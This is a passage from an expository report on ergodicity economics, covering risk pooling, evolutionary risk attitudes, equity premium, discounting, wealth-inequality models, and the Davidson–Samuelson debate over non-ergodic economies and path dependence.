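The insurer in the example needs about $28 more than the expected payout to make the contract worthwhile. This margin shrinks in proportion as the insurer's wealth grows, to less than $3 at $10 million and about 3 cents at $1 billion. For a very large insurer, maximising growth is therefore almost the same as maximising expected profit. Borch, in *Reformulation of Some Problems in the Theory of Risk*, notes that classical actuarial theory deals only in expected values and defines the net premium as the expected value of the claims. A real insurer must charge more because, as Peters and Adamou point out, any insurer of finite wealth that charges only the net premium will eventually go bankrupt.

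An insurer also gets close to the expected value by selling many policies. If it insures 10,000 of these ships and their fates are independent, about 500 sink, and the cost per ship is typically within about $75 of $1,700. But if all the ships sail through the same storm, the insurer may have to pay $340 million at once.

### When the same luck strikes everyone

In the coin toss, sharing achieves nothing if a single coin decides the result for the whole group. Everyone's money rises by 50% or falls by 40% together, so there is nothing to even out. Most real groups are somewhere between this case and complete independence, because neighbours have the same weather and workers in one town depend on the same employers. If the correlation between any two partners' luck is ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, Peters and Adamou show that the long-run growth rate is:

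μ − σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/(2N)

As N grows, this approaches μ − ρσ²/2, so a group can never remove the luck its members share. The table gives growth per unit of time for μ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.2, which are close to the values in the coin toss.

| Partners | Independent luck | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5% | −5% | −5% |
| 2 | 0% | −2.5% | −5% |
| 3 | 1.7% | −1.7% | −5% |
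| 10 | 4% | −0.5% | −5% |
| Limit of a very large group | 5% | 0% | −5% |

Two partners whose luck is exactly opposite do better than any of these groups. Their fluctuations cancel completely, so they grow at the full rate of 5%.

### What evolution favours

Economists who study the evolution of preferences had already made this distinction. Arthur Robson showed in 1996 that a population grows faster in the long run when risk falls on individuals separately than when it strikes everyone at once, and that natural selection should therefore make people more averse to shared risks. Steiner, Robson and colleagues put both cases in one model. Each member of a very large population repeatedly chooses an action, and a random factor then multiplies that member's wealth or number of descendants.

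If chance affects each member of a population separately, the population grows fastest when everyone picks the action with the highest expected growth factor. If one event determines everyone's outcome, the population grows fastest by maximising the average logarithm of its total growth factor. *The origin of risk aversion (2014)* reports the same contrast for reproduction, where selection leads to risk neutrality when risks are independent and to risk aversion when they are correlated.

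Collins illustrates this with an example from the financial economist Andrew Lo about imaginary animals called tribbles. Each tribble breeds once, in a valley or on a plateau, and has three offspring. In the 75% of generations that are sunny, the young on the plateau die. In the rest, floods kill the young in the valley. If each family had its own weather, the population would grow fastest with all tribbles breeding in the valley, multiplying by 2.25 each generation. But they all have the same weather, so a population that breeds only in the valley dies out in the first rainy generation. The population grows fastest if 75% breed in the valley and 25% on the plateau, when it multiplies by about 1.71 a generation in the long run.

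On average, each tribble's offspring make up the same share of the next generation whether or not it breeds on the plateau. The few that breed there have only a 25% chance of success, but when it rains their young are the only survivors. So if one counts success as a share of the next generation, they aren't sacrificing themselves for the others, even though their young will probably die.

Shared risk can thus favour a population whose members behave differently, whereas ergodicity economics predicts that everyone in the same circumstances will behave alike. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) finds that the best population contains a range of attitudes to risk, and that spreading η evenly between 0 and 2 comes close to the optimum. Suppose again that animals can have one offspring for certain or gamble on 1.5 or 0.6, and that one coin toss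 decides the result for all the gamblers. If every animal had η = 1, all would refuse the gamble and the population would never grow. With η spread evenly from 0 to 2, the boldest quarter would accept, which matches the best stake of 25%, and the population would grow by about 0.62% a generation.

The contrast between individual and shared risk depends on how quickly luck averages out. Steiner and colleagues show that as periods with independent luck get shorter and the growth in each shrinks in proportion, the best choices under the two kinds of risk converge. In geometric Brownian motion, the fluctuations shrink more slowly than the length of the period, so the difference of σ²/2 remains.

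*Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving (2020)* considers the case where parents tend to pass their luck on to their children. The population then grows faster than the expected number of offspring would suggest, because lucky families stay lucky and come to make up most of the population. Even a very large population can therefore grow at a different rate from the expected value.

These results concern what spreads, which need not be good for individuals. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* argues that maximising long-run growth is much better justified in biology than in investing, where it is the best policy only for people with logarithmic utility. When risks are independent, a gene's copies in lucky animals make up for those in unlucky ones, but the unlucky animals get nothing back. Steiner and colleagues prove that nearly all the wealth in a population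 with independent risks ends up with a group whose share of the population shrinks towards zero. The population's total wealth follows the expected value, but almost no individual member's wealth does.

Mainstream economists have also studied how sharing affects growth. In *Growth and Redistribution*, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025) extend Kelly's theory of investment to a whole economy. They find that the growth-maximising policy moves wealth from people who have been lucky to people who have done badly, much as the players in the trio do after every round.

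## Can growth-maximising explain stock returns, discounting and wealth inequality?

Peters and his colleagues have also used their approach to explain why shares earn more than cash, why people prefer to get money sooner rather than later, and why a few people own so much of the wealth. Economists already had theories of all three, so the new explanations have to fit the facts better or assume less.

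### Why do shares earn more than cash?

Under the Kelly criterion, an investor holds a proportion (μ − r)/σ² of their wealth in shares, where r is the safe interest rate. If this comes to 1, they put all their money in shares and borrow nothing. Peters and Adamou (2011), in *Leverage efficiency*, argue that markets push the best proportion towards 1. Shares would then return more than cash by:

μ − r = σ²

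At a volatility of 20%, the predicted premium of shares over cash is 4% a year. Itô's correction subtracts half of that, so over a long time an investor's shares outgrow cash by 2% a year.

Peters had guessed this in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (2009). Suppose the best proportion were 1.5. Investors would borrow to buy more shares, which would push up share prices and interest rates and so reduce the gap between the return on shares and the interest rate. Prices would also swing more, because lenders force indebted investors to sell when prices fall. Both effects lower the best proportion. Also, not everyone can borrow to buy shares, because someone has to lend the money. The argument is weaker below 1. Peters at first expected investors to sell shares until lower prices made them attractive again, but Peters and Adamou later found no such pressure between 0 and 1. For that range,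 they rely mainly on trading costs and the low interest that banks pay on deposits.

They tested the idea on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from August 1955 to March 2017. They calculated how much an investor would have ended up with by keeping a fixed proportion of their wealth in the index, rebalancing every day. The best proportion was 1.17. Anyone at 4.89 or above would have lost everything on 19 October 1987, when the index fell by 20.47%. When they assumed that borrowers paid a higher interest rate than savers earned, and that every trade cost 0.2%, the best proportion was exactly 1.

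The exact figure is less impressive than it sounds, because these costs penalise every proportion except 0 and 1. If borrowers paid two percentage points more than savers earned, the best proportion would be exactly 1 for any excess drift μ − r between about 2.5% and 4.5%. The figure of 1.17 avoids this problem but is imprecise. By Peters and Adamou's formula, its standard deviation is 1/(σ√T), or about 0.8 for their 62 years, so the true value could be anywhere from 0 to nearly 3.

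This imprecision matters because expected utility theory makes a similar prediction. Under that theory, the best proportion is (μ − r)/(ησ²). If all investors want neither to borrow nor to hold cash, this proportion must equal 1, so the excess return μ − r is ησ² and the growth-maximising proportion is η. Leverage efficiency is the case η = 1, and a measurement of 1.17 with a standard deviation of 0.8 is too imprecise to distinguish it from η = 2.

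The data also seem to leave out dividends, although Peters and Adamou describe their prices as adjusted for them. In their figures, cash grew by 4.9% a year and shares by 1.7 points more, which multiplies money invested in shares by about 58 over the period. The index without dividends rose almost as much, from about 42 to about 2,370, or 56-fold. Dividends added roughly 3% a year, so including them would raise the excess drift from 2.9% to about 6% and the best proportion to about 2.4. Peters and Adamou's proposed formula for a central bank's interest rate, μ − σ², would then give more than 8% instead of the 5.3% they report.

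In 1985, the economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott described the equity premium puzzle. From 1889 to 1978, American shares returned about 7% a year after inflation, and safe assets less than 1%. In the standard model, investors demand extra return on shares because shares do badly when people have to cut their spending. But total spending varied so little from year to year that the model could not produce a premium above 0.35 percentage points while keeping the safe rate realistic, even with η as high as 10.

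Peters and Adamou consider the puzzle resolved because shares outgrew cash by 1.7%, close to the 1.4% they predict. But they derive the premium from the volatility of share prices and ignore spending, which is central to the puzzle. Someone who kept all their wealth in shares and spent a fixed fraction of it every year would see their spending swing as much as the market. People's actual spending is far steadier, yet shares have paid a high premium. The prediction is also too low for Mehra and Prescott's data. Shares had a volatility of about 16.5%, so the predicted premium, σ², is 2.7%, less than half the premium they found.

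### Why do people discount the future?

Most people would rather have $100 now than $100 in a year. In the standard theory, which Paul Samuelson set out in 1937, they multiply the value of a payment delayed by D by e^(−rD). Under this rule, someone who prefers $150 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve must still prefer the $150 a year later, when the $100 is available at once. In experiments, however, many people switch to the smaller payment as it gets closer. Psychologists therefore often use hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the delayed payment by 1/(1 + kD) instead and treats k as a measure of a person's impatience.

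Adamou and colleagues derive both formulas for a person who faces no risk and wants their wealth to grow as fast as possible. The formula depends on how their wealth grows and on whether taking the earlier payment lets them start earning the next one sooner. In the table, H is the wait until the earlier payment and D is the further wait until the later one.

| | Gains add | Gains compound at rate r |
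|---|---|---|
| Next choice comes at a fixed time | no discounting | e^(−rD) |
| Next choice comes when the payment arrives | 1/(1 + D/H) | about e^(−rD)/(1 + D/H) for small payments |

Denise, their day labourer, is in the top row. She should take the larger, later payment unless she can invest the earlier one. If she can, the earlier payment would earn interest until the later one arrived, which gives exponential discounting.

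Their freelancer is in the bottom row and should compare income per month. Suppose one project pays $100 and another pays $150 a month later. If the payments are three and four months away, they bring in $33.33 and $37.50 a month, so the larger one is better. If they are one and two months away, they bring in $100 and $75, so the smaller one is better. The freelancer's preference switches when the first payment is two months away, although the goal is still the fastest growth. This is hyperbolic discounting with k equal to 1/H, which depends on the timing of the payments and not on the person's psychology.

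Biologists and psychologists had already worked out much of this. The idea of maximising the rate of gain goes back to a 1959 model of hunting predators, and the psychologists Myerson and Green had noted by 1995 that k should equal 1/H. Adamou and colleagues extend the idea to compounding wealth, where it also predicts that richer people are more patient. In their example, someone who can earn 3% interest chooses between $1,000 in one year and $2,500 in two. With $500 to start with, their wealth grows at a rate of 1.1 a year if they take the $1,000 and 0.9 if they wait. With $5,500, the rates are 0.19 and 0.21, so waiting is better. The better choice changes at a starting wealth of about $2,277.

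Surveys do find that patient people tend to be wealthier. But patient people also save more, so their patience may have made them rich.

The freelancer's situation is a poor match for the experiments. A student who picks the earlier of two payments usually can't start earning another one sooner, so the top row of the table applies, which doesn't allow for switching. The theory also breaks down when the first payment is nearly immediate. Taken literally, it ranks $1 in an hour above $100 in a week, because a dollar an hour is the faster rate. Adamou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and link it to the assumption that a person could repeat the choice for a long time. They agree with the biologist Alex Kacelnik that people and animals may respond to one-off offers with habits that evolved for repeated ones. That is plausible, but it explains the choice by inherited psychology instead of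 the person's circumstances.

The main rival explanation is that promised payments are risky. If a payment has a constant chance of falling through in each period, a person who cares about its expected value discounts exponentially. If they don't know that chance, they should become more confident in the promise the longer it survives, and this can produce hyperbolic discounting. Adamou and colleagues object that experimenters promise payments that are certain. The objection is fair, but their own explanation also relies on something the experiments leave out.

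### What if the date itself is random?

Berman and Kirstein (2021), in *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries*, study choices where the amount is certain but the date is not. Suppose somebody can have $100 in exactly ten weeks, or toss a coin that decides whether they get it in five weeks or fifteen. If they repeat either choice many times, starting a new round whenever the last one pays, a round lasts ten weeks on average and they earn $10 a week. The expected value of the weekly rate for the coin toss is higher:

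½ × $100/5 + ½ × $100/15 = $13.33

Nobody earns this much by repeating the toss, because the slow rounds take up three quarters of the time.

The ergodicity transformation can often make the two averages agree when amounts are random, but no function of wealth can do so when dates are random, because it would have to give the same $100 different values depending on the dates. It would have to count the $100 as $75 to bring $13.33 down to $10, but as $96 if the two dates were eight and twelve weeks.

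The time-average rule therefore differs from expected utility theory in more than its choice of utility function. Berman and Kirstein admit in an appendix that it can violate the independence axiom when the payments differ. For example, $12 in one week is better than $100 in ten, because it brings in $12 a week instead of $10. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether people get the payment they chose or only $10 after ten weeks. Someone who chose the $100 then earns $110 in twenty weeks on average, or $5.50 a week, while someone who chose the $12 earns $22 in eleven weeks, or $2 a week. The $100 is now the better choice, although under the independence axiom the toss should make no difference. This seems reasonable for somebody who can repeat the choice, because each slow round delays the next one.

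The standard theory of discounting predicts that people prefer the random date, because getting money five weeks early raises its value to them more than getting it five weeks late lowers it. The time-average rule predicts that they don't care. In an experiment published in 2020, DeJarnette and colleagues gave 196 students such choices, and between 37% and 73% picked the less risky date, depending on the question. In a 2007 experiment by Onay and Öncüler, with 55 students and no money at stake, the range was 22% to 75% for gains.

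In both experiments, more people chose the less risky date when the expected rate was further above the time average. Berman and Kirstein take this as evidence against the standard theory, which predicts the opposite, but they concede the results neither support nor falsify the time-average rule, which predicts no pattern. Other researchers suggest that people misjudge probabilities or dislike ambiguity, and a known date also makes planning easier. Studies of many other species find that animals consistently prefer the random delay, which doesn't fit the time-average rule either.

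A better test would offer a choice between $100 in exactly nine weeks and $100 in either five or fifteen weeks, depending on the coin toss. The fixed date has the higher time average, at $11.11 a week against $10, but the toss has the higher expected rate. Berman and Kirstein propose experiments of this kind.

### Why is wealth so unequal?

The work on inequality models a population whose wealth compounds with random gains and losses, without assuming that people maximise growth or make any choices. Suppose that everyone starts with the same wealth, and each person's wealth then follows an independent geometric Brownian motion with a volatility of 16% a year. After 100 years, the richest 1% own about 23% of all wealth. After 400 years, they own about 81%, even though nobody is more skilled or thrifty.

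Economists had known for decades that wealth or income spreads without limit in such a model. *The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) traces random-growth theories of income back to 1953. It notes that all theories of top inequality add something to stop the spread, such as a lower limit on income or young workers replacing people who die. The distribution then settles into a stable shape with a Pareto tail, in which the number of people richer than W is proportional to W^−α. A smaller α means more inequality.

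The physicists Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, stop the spread with trade. Everyone spends a fraction J of their wealth each year on what others produce. If everyone trades with everyone else, then in this report's notation:

α = 1 + 2J/σ²

With J at 1% and a volatility of 14%, α is 2, so doubling the wealth threshold cuts the number of people above it to a quarter. More trade makes wealth more equal. If each person has only a few trading partners and trades little with them, α can fall below 1, and a handful of people then own a large part of total wealth, however large the population. In this model, income taxes reduce inequality, but a capital tax can increase it if the state also taxes income and does not redistribute the capital tax revenue.

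Berman, Peters and Adamou (2016), in *Far from equilibrium*, use essentially the same equation, but read the exchange as redistribution:

dx = x(μ dt + σ dW) − τ(x − X) dt

Here X is average wealth, and τ is the share of wealth that each person pays into a pot every year. The pot is then split equally. If τ is 2% and X is $100,000, a millionaire pays in $20,000 and gets $2,000 back, and someone with nothing gets $2,000.

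Berman and colleagues simulated a million people and chose the τ for each year from 1917 to 2012 that best reproduced the wealth shares of the richest Americans. Averaged over ten years, τ peaked at about 2% a year and was negative from the mid-1980s on. With a τ of −1%, everyone pays in $1,000 and gets back 1% of their own wealth, so a millionaire gains $9,000 and someone with nothing goes $1,000 into debt. When τ is negative, the distribution of wealth never settles. Peters recalls in *Wealth* that they had expected τ to be around 5% and first suspected a bug when some simulated people had negative wealth. He points out that the poorer half of Americans together own roughly nothing, which means many of them must be in debt.

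Even at the highest τ they found, the distribution would take about 50 years to settle, so researchers who assume it has already settled may misjudge what is happening. The published version, *Wealth Inequality and the Ergodic Hypothesis* (2021), limits this conclusion to "this model for these data". Gabaix and colleagues similarly found that the income distribution in standard random-growth models changes far too slowly to explain the rise in top incomes since the 1970s. They address this by letting some people's incomes grow much faster than others' for a time, or by letting some shocks affect high incomes more than low ones.

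The two remedies are hard to tell apart in data on wealth shares. A τ of −1% gives a person with ten times the average wealth an extra 0.9% a year, the same as a return 0.9 percentage points higher. A negative τ therefore means that inequality has grown faster than luck alone would make it grow in the model, which can happen without the poor paying the rich. The estimate also depends on how much luck the model assumes. Berman and colleagues take σ from the Dow Jones index, whose swings affect all shareholders together, whereas the luck in the model should differ between people. They report that any fixed σ between 10% and 20% gives much the same result.

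Economists have tried to separate the causes that τ combines. Blanchet (2023), in *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, studies the United States since 1962 and attributes the top 1%'s rising share of wealth to higher saving at the top, higher returns and more unequal earnings. Farmer (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality*, describes a theory he developed with Bouchaud, in which people can never learn enough from the past to agree about the future. They argue that this lasting disagreement makes wealth much more unequal than income.

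Falling interest rates may also help explain rising wealth inequality. *Financial and Total Wealth Inequality with Declining Interest Rates* reports that since the Second World War the richest tenth's share of financial wealth has tended to rise when real interest rates fell. Falling rates raise the price of long-lived assets, which would benefit those who own the most of them. Peters speculates that rising inequality may instead cause rates to fall, because poor people who keep going deeper into debt while their incomes stagnate can keep up their payments only if interest rates fall.

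## What do Keynesian and complexity economists mean by a non-ergodic economy?

Peters calls wealth in the repeated coin toss non-ergodic, although the player knows every probability in the game. Since the early 1980s, some Keynesian economists have used the same word for an economy in which nobody can know the probabilities, however much data they collect. Economists who study complex systems usually use it for a process in which small early accidents determine where the process ends up. Accepting one of these claims does not commit anyone to the others.

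### Futures without odds

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risks people can measure from uncertainty they cannot. A champagne maker knows roughly what share of the bottles will burst and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. There is no past record for estimating the odds of a new kind of business, and Knight thought firms earn profits for bearing this uncertainty.

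John Maynard Keynes published a related argument in the same year, in *A Treatise on Probability*. Taylor and Janeway, in *Janeway on Ramsey and Keynes*, describe his view that some events have no numerical odds. In his example, someone going for a walk sees a high barometer and black clouds. The signs conflict and nothing determines how much weight each deserves, so Keynes thought it rational to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

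The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey replied that a person's bets reveal a probability for any event. Someone who would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is acting on a probability of 30%. Modern expected utility theory follows Ramsey. But under his method, two well-informed people could put the chance of a war within twenty years at 5% and 60%, and no evidence would settle which was right. (Some later models let a person hold a range of probabilities instead of one.) Janeway adds that the probabilities cannot sum to one if nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes.

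Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, gives examples of what he means by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain, and the weather is only moderately so. But there is no basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. "We simply do not know," he writes. People still have to act, so they assume that the present is a good guide to the future, trust current prices and copy each other. The opinions they form this way have little basis, so they can change suddenly.

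The British economist George Shackle went further, arguing that the future does not yet exist because people's choices will create it. A firm that builds a large factory permanently changes its market, so it cannot repeat the decision under similar conditions to work out the odds. In *Uncertainty is central to Keynesian economics*, Hail connects this view with the work of Paul Davidson, the American economist who brought the word "ergodic" into the argument.

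### Samuelson's remark and Davidson's target

In *Samuelson and the Keynes/Post Keynesian Revolution*, Davidson points out that forecasters would ideally estimate the probabilities of future events from a sample of the future, but have to use past data instead. He explains that this works if the economy is an ergodic random process, because one long history then reveals the probabilities at any date, and the future is the "statistical shadow" of the past. He holds that the economy is not ergodic for important economic decisions, and that Keynes had rejected the assumption without knowing the word "ergodic".

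He attributes the assumption to Paul Samuelson. In *What Classical and Neoclassical Monetary Theory Really Was*, Samuelson (1968) recalls that as a student in the 1930s he believed, as older economists did, that an economy would settle into the same long-run position wherever it started. He named this belief the "ergodic hypothesis" by analogy with physics. He mentions the Victorian writer Harriet Martineau, who thought that if the state redivided income every morning, the rich would be back in their comfortable beds by night.

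His example has equal numbers of men and women. Everyone spends three quarters of their money on goods made by their own sex and a quarter on goods made by the other. Each group has $100, and then the women receive another $100. The women's holdings fall from $200 to $175 and then $162.50, while the men's rise from $100 to $125 and then $137.50, and both approach $150. In the long run, women also hold any given dollar half the time, which equals the eventual probability that a woman holds it on any given day. So the example is ergodic in Peters's sense too, once the effect of the starting point has worn off.

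Samuelson wrote that without ergodicity the subject would pass from science into "the realm of genuine history". Davidson reads this as a demand that economists assume ergodicity if they want economics to be a hard science. That reading is strained, because Samuelson calls the model oversimplified and says in a footnote that economists in their "more realistic moods" used models in which the past leaves permanent marks. His example is that Spain was never the same after Columbus. Rod O'Donnell, an economist who has written at length on Keynes, adds that Davidson cannot accuse mainstream economists of treating their assumptions as universal truths while also quoting them admitting that the assumptions are unreal.

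Kirstein (2015), in *From the Ergodic Hypothesis in Physics to the Ergodic Axiom in Economics*, traces how Samuelson got the idea. At Harvard he was a disciple of Edwin Wilson, who had been a student of Josiah Willard Gibbs, one of the founders of statistical mechanics. Samuelson later called himself "kind of a grandson to Gibbs". Kirstein argues that, through this line of teachers, an assumption physicists had made to simplify their calculations became an unspoken axiom of economics. This lineage explains the vocabulary, but the belief that an economy's starting point eventually stops mattering cannot have come from physics, because Martineau was writing in the 1830s, decades before Boltzmann.

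### Money and unemployment

Davidson mainly wants to explain why people hold money and why they lose their jobs. Keynes had asked why anyone "outside a lunatic asylum" would store wealth as money, which earns nothing, when other assets pay interest. He answered that holding money calms people who distrust their own forecasts. When this distrust grows, they demand a higher interest rate before they will part with cash. Higher rates lower the prices of existing buildings and machines. Once existing ones sell for less than new ones cost to produce, firms stop investing and lay off workers.

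In many standard models, a rise in saving need not reduce employment, because the savings buy something that workers make. If people stored their wealth in peanuts, extra saving would create work for peanut farmers. Davidson objects that people save in money, which employers cannot hire workers to produce. He also thinks that savers who want safety will not switch to houses or machines when safe assets become expensive. Unemployment can therefore last even if wages and prices are perfectly flexible. Cutting wages does not reliably help, because it also reduces what workers can spend.

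Davidson (2009), in *Can future systemic financial risks be quantified?*, applies the argument to the financial crisis. Banks had sold clients long-term debts that could be resold at regular auctions, and some bank representatives described the debts as equivalent to cash. In early 2008 thousands of these markets failed for lack of buyers, and the banks that ran them had no duty to buy. A market maker is a dealer obliged to keep prices orderly by buying when others will not. Davidson wants regulators either to close public markets that lack one or to warn investors that they may be unable to sell.

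Keeping cash is sensible even when the odds are known. A household with a known 10% chance each month of a $1,000 repair bill has reason to do it. In Samuelson's own model, people hold money because they cannot foresee the timing of payments, although the payments follow probability laws. Uncertainty in Knight's and Keynes's sense adds a reason for the desire for cash to jump when no measurable fact has changed. Keynes needed such a reason to explain slumps.

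Davidson also goes too far in claiming that nobody could default if the future were ergodic. Someone who borrows to bet on a fair die can go bankrupt. The models he attacks exclude default by separately assuming that everyone always keeps within a lifetime budget.

### Is non-ergodicity the same as not knowing?

O'Donnell (2014), in *A critique of the ergodic/nonergodic approach to uncertainty*, argues that Keynes abandoned the assumption of perfect knowledge, not an axiom about random processes. On this view, uncertainty comes from the limits of human abilities, whether or not the economy is ergodic. According to Voss (2016), O'Donnell also thinks Davidson wrongly attributes Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty to Keynes.

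Earlier examples support O'Donnell. The savings account with a guaranteed return and the two trick dice are non-ergodic, like the coin toss. Yet the account's future balance can be calculated in advance, and one roll of a trick die is enough to predict all its later rolls.

Uncertainty can also remain when a process is ergodic. Suppose an economy has good and bad phases, with a 1% chance each year of switching from one to the other. Over many thousands of years it spends half its time in each. But someone with thirty years of data has a 74% chance of having seen only one phase, and could easily mistake it for the normal state. Álvarez and Ehnts (2016), in *Samuelson and Davidson on ergodicity*, give chaotic systems as another example. If a measurement error doubles at every step, an error of one part in a million grows as large as the whole system after about twenty steps, even if the system's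 long-run averages are stable.

O'Donnell's most awkward question for Davidson is how anyone could find out that the economy is non-ergodic. Time averages settle only in the limit, so no finite record can prove that an economy is ergodic or that it isn't. According to Olesen (2016), in *Was Paul Davidson right in using the ENE-approach?*, Davidson answered that by this reasoning astronomers could not know that they can predict eclipses. He also asked why governments should intervene if policymakers understand the economy no better than anyone else. O'Donnell replied that he had been writing only about economics. The eclipse example does not help Davidson anyway, because astronomers predict eclipses from the laws of motion, not by averaging past eclipses. As for government intervention, a case for market makers requires only that investors cannot tell whether the economy is ergodic, not proof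 that it is non-ergodic.

Davidson also believes that the future of an ergodic economy is already fixed, so government action is as useless as a law against eclipses. But a fair coin is ergodic, and its next toss is still open. A government can also change the rules of an ergodic economy. In Samuelson's example, giving money to the women has no lasting effect on how the total is divided. If a new policy led women to spend half their money on men's goods instead of a quarter, though, the $300 would settle at $100 for the women and $200 for the men. The economy would still be ergodic, but the policy would have permanently changed how the money is divided.

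Rosser (2015), in *Reconsidering ergodicity and fundamental uncertainty*, examines both positions. According to Olesen, Rosser credits Davidson for campaigning against theories that assume people know the true probabilities, but thinks that Keynes reached his view by a different route and that what mattered to Keynes was the lack of a probability distribution. Álvarez and Ehnts would drop the word "ergodic" from the debate and distinguish randomness that has stable probabilities from randomness that does not. That seems right, and it would take little away from Davidson's argument, because his claims about money depend on people being unable to calculate the odds, not on a theorem about averages.

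The odds are unstable partly because forecasts change the outcomes they predict. Kay (2022), in *Ergodicity*, gives American mortgages as an example. Lenders expected past default rates to continue, so they lent to people unlike the borrowers behind those rates. Poitras (2013), in *Ergodicity and the History of Neoclassical Economic Theory*, describes a related difficulty. Economists usually see one history and cannot rerun it as a physicist might rerun an experiment, so they need an assumption like stable odds to use statistics at all.

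### How accidents become permanent

Brian Arthur, an economist long associated with the Santa Fe Institute, studied the kind of history that Samuelson had set aside. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, he calls a market non-ergodic when small events "are not always averaged away" and can decide which product wins.

Arthur and his colleagues studied this with urns. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and another of the same colour is added. In a stronger version, three balls are drawn at each step, each put back before the next draw, and a ball is added of whichever colour came up more often. This resembles the choice of a buyer who asks three owners which product they chose and follows the majority. The table shows a run in which the balls added are red, red, white and red.

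| Red balls | White balls | Chance that the next is red, one draw | Chance that the next is red, three draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 74% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 84% |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 67% | 74% |

With one draw, the share of red balls eventually settles, but before the first draw every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After the four additions in the table, red has a 13 in 16 chance of ending up in the majority. With three draws, one colour's share almost always approaches 100%. In both versions, the expected share of red calculated at the start is one half for every future date, but the share in any particular urn settles at a different value.

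These urns are also a counterexample to Davidson. If an urn with one draw holds 600 red balls and 400 white ones, its final share of red will typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of 60%. We can therefore predict this urn's future very well from its past, but its past doesn't help us predict what a new urn will do.

Adding five white balls at the start raises the expected final share of white from 50% to 86%, but adding them when there are already 600 red and 400 white raises it only from 40% to 40.3%. A government that wants to influence such a market should therefore act early, but that is when it knows least about which product will turn out best.

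Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, describes buyers who choose between two technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose that one kind of buyer values technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, that the other kind values A at 8 and B at 10, and that each new buyer is equally likely to be of either kind. Each sale of A adds 1 to its value for everyone, and each sale of B adds 2. If the first three buyers are all of the first kind, which has a 1 in 8 chance, A is then worth 11 to the second kind and B is still worth only 10, so everyone buys A from then on. After 100 sales A is worth about 110, whereas B would have been worth about 210 if everyone had bought it.

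The owner of B could prevent this by selling cheaply at first, so a poor technology is most likely to win when nobody owns the better one or foresees how much it will improve. *Path Dependence*, an online encyclopedia article on economic history, mentions the standard railway gauge as a case of lock-in. Mainstream economists accepted Arthur's models more readily than Davidson's axioms. In his *Foreword* to Arthur's book, Kenneth Arrow praises the papers for making clear which models have which implications.

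### Losses that end the game

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, draws on Peters and Gell-Mann for a narrower argument about ruin. In *Skin in the Game* (2018), he compares a hundred people who each spend a day at a casino with one person who goes on a hundred days in a row. If the 28th visitor goes bust, the 29th is unaffected, but a lone gambler who goes bust on day 28 can't play on the remaining days.

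Suppose a bet adds 5% to a player's wealth 99 times out of 100 and otherwise takes everything. Its expected gain is almost 4% a round. After 100 rounds, the player's expected wealth is 48 times the starting sum, but there is a 63% chance of having nothing. After 1,000 rounds, only about one player in 23,000 has any money left. A player in the repeated coin toss can recover from a bad run with enough luck, but a ruined player has nothing left to bet and so can't win the money back.

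The argument is strongest when the risk is frequent and stays constant. A one-in-a-million risk of death, taken every day for fifty years, adds up to only 1.8%, which most people would accept for something they enjoyed. If a risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the total never exceeds 2%, however many times someone takes it. Taleb replies that people should add up all the risks they take. Fifty separate one-in-a-million risks a day would kill about 60% of people within fifty years. He is strictest about risks to humanity as a whole, because other people survive one person's death but nobody would survive extinction.

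### Where the theories conflict

Peters takes the odds and the dynamics as known, and tells the player to choose whatever grows fastest. Because changes in the logarithm of wealth are ergodic in the coin toss, a player who did not know the odds could learn the growth rate by watching the tosses. After 10,000 tosses, the observed average would typically be within 0.005 of the true −0.053. Peters therefore needs a version of the assumption that Davidson rejects. If Davidson is right about the price of copper in twenty years, a company considering a mine has no long-run growth rate to maximise. Keynes would expect the company to follow the general mood and keep some cash.

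Kay makes this objection to the Copenhagen experiments. He regards them as "small-world" problems, in which the choices and odds are fully specified, and thinks very few decisions in business and finance are like that. He recommends studying how good decision-makers cope rather than devising new axioms. He is right about large, unrepeatable decisions, such as his example of the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. But insurers and long-term savers repeatedly face similar choices, and for them rough odds are much better than none.

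Arthur is closer to Peters, because the odds at every step in Arthur's models are known. But his advice is about a whole market instead of one person's stakes. A growth rate does little to help buyers choose between technologies A and B, because each buyer does best by following the crowd, even though everyone may end up worse off.

Peters and Taleb also disagree about the bet that occasionally takes everything. Under the Kelly criterion, a player who knows that the chance of losing is 1% should stake 79% of their wealth each round, and their wealth would grow by about 2.3% a round. If the chance is really 3%, the same stake shrinks their wealth by about 0.9% a round. Past results are a poor guide to the true chance, because a bet with a 3% chance of disaster has a 22% chance of going fifty rounds without one. If the player stakes half as much, their wealth grows by 1.4% a round if the chance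 is 1%, and by about 0.4% if it is 3%.

Halving the stake protects against a moderate error in the odds, but not against odds that nobody can estimate. In that case, Taleb recommends keeping most of one's money somewhere extremely safe and gambling only what one can afford to lose, which doesn't require knowing the gamble's probabilities. But the rest of the money still needs a safe place, and many of the investors who were stuck with unsaleable securities in 2008 had thought those securities were as safe as cash.

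## Has economics' mathematics of randomness barely changed since the seventeenth century?

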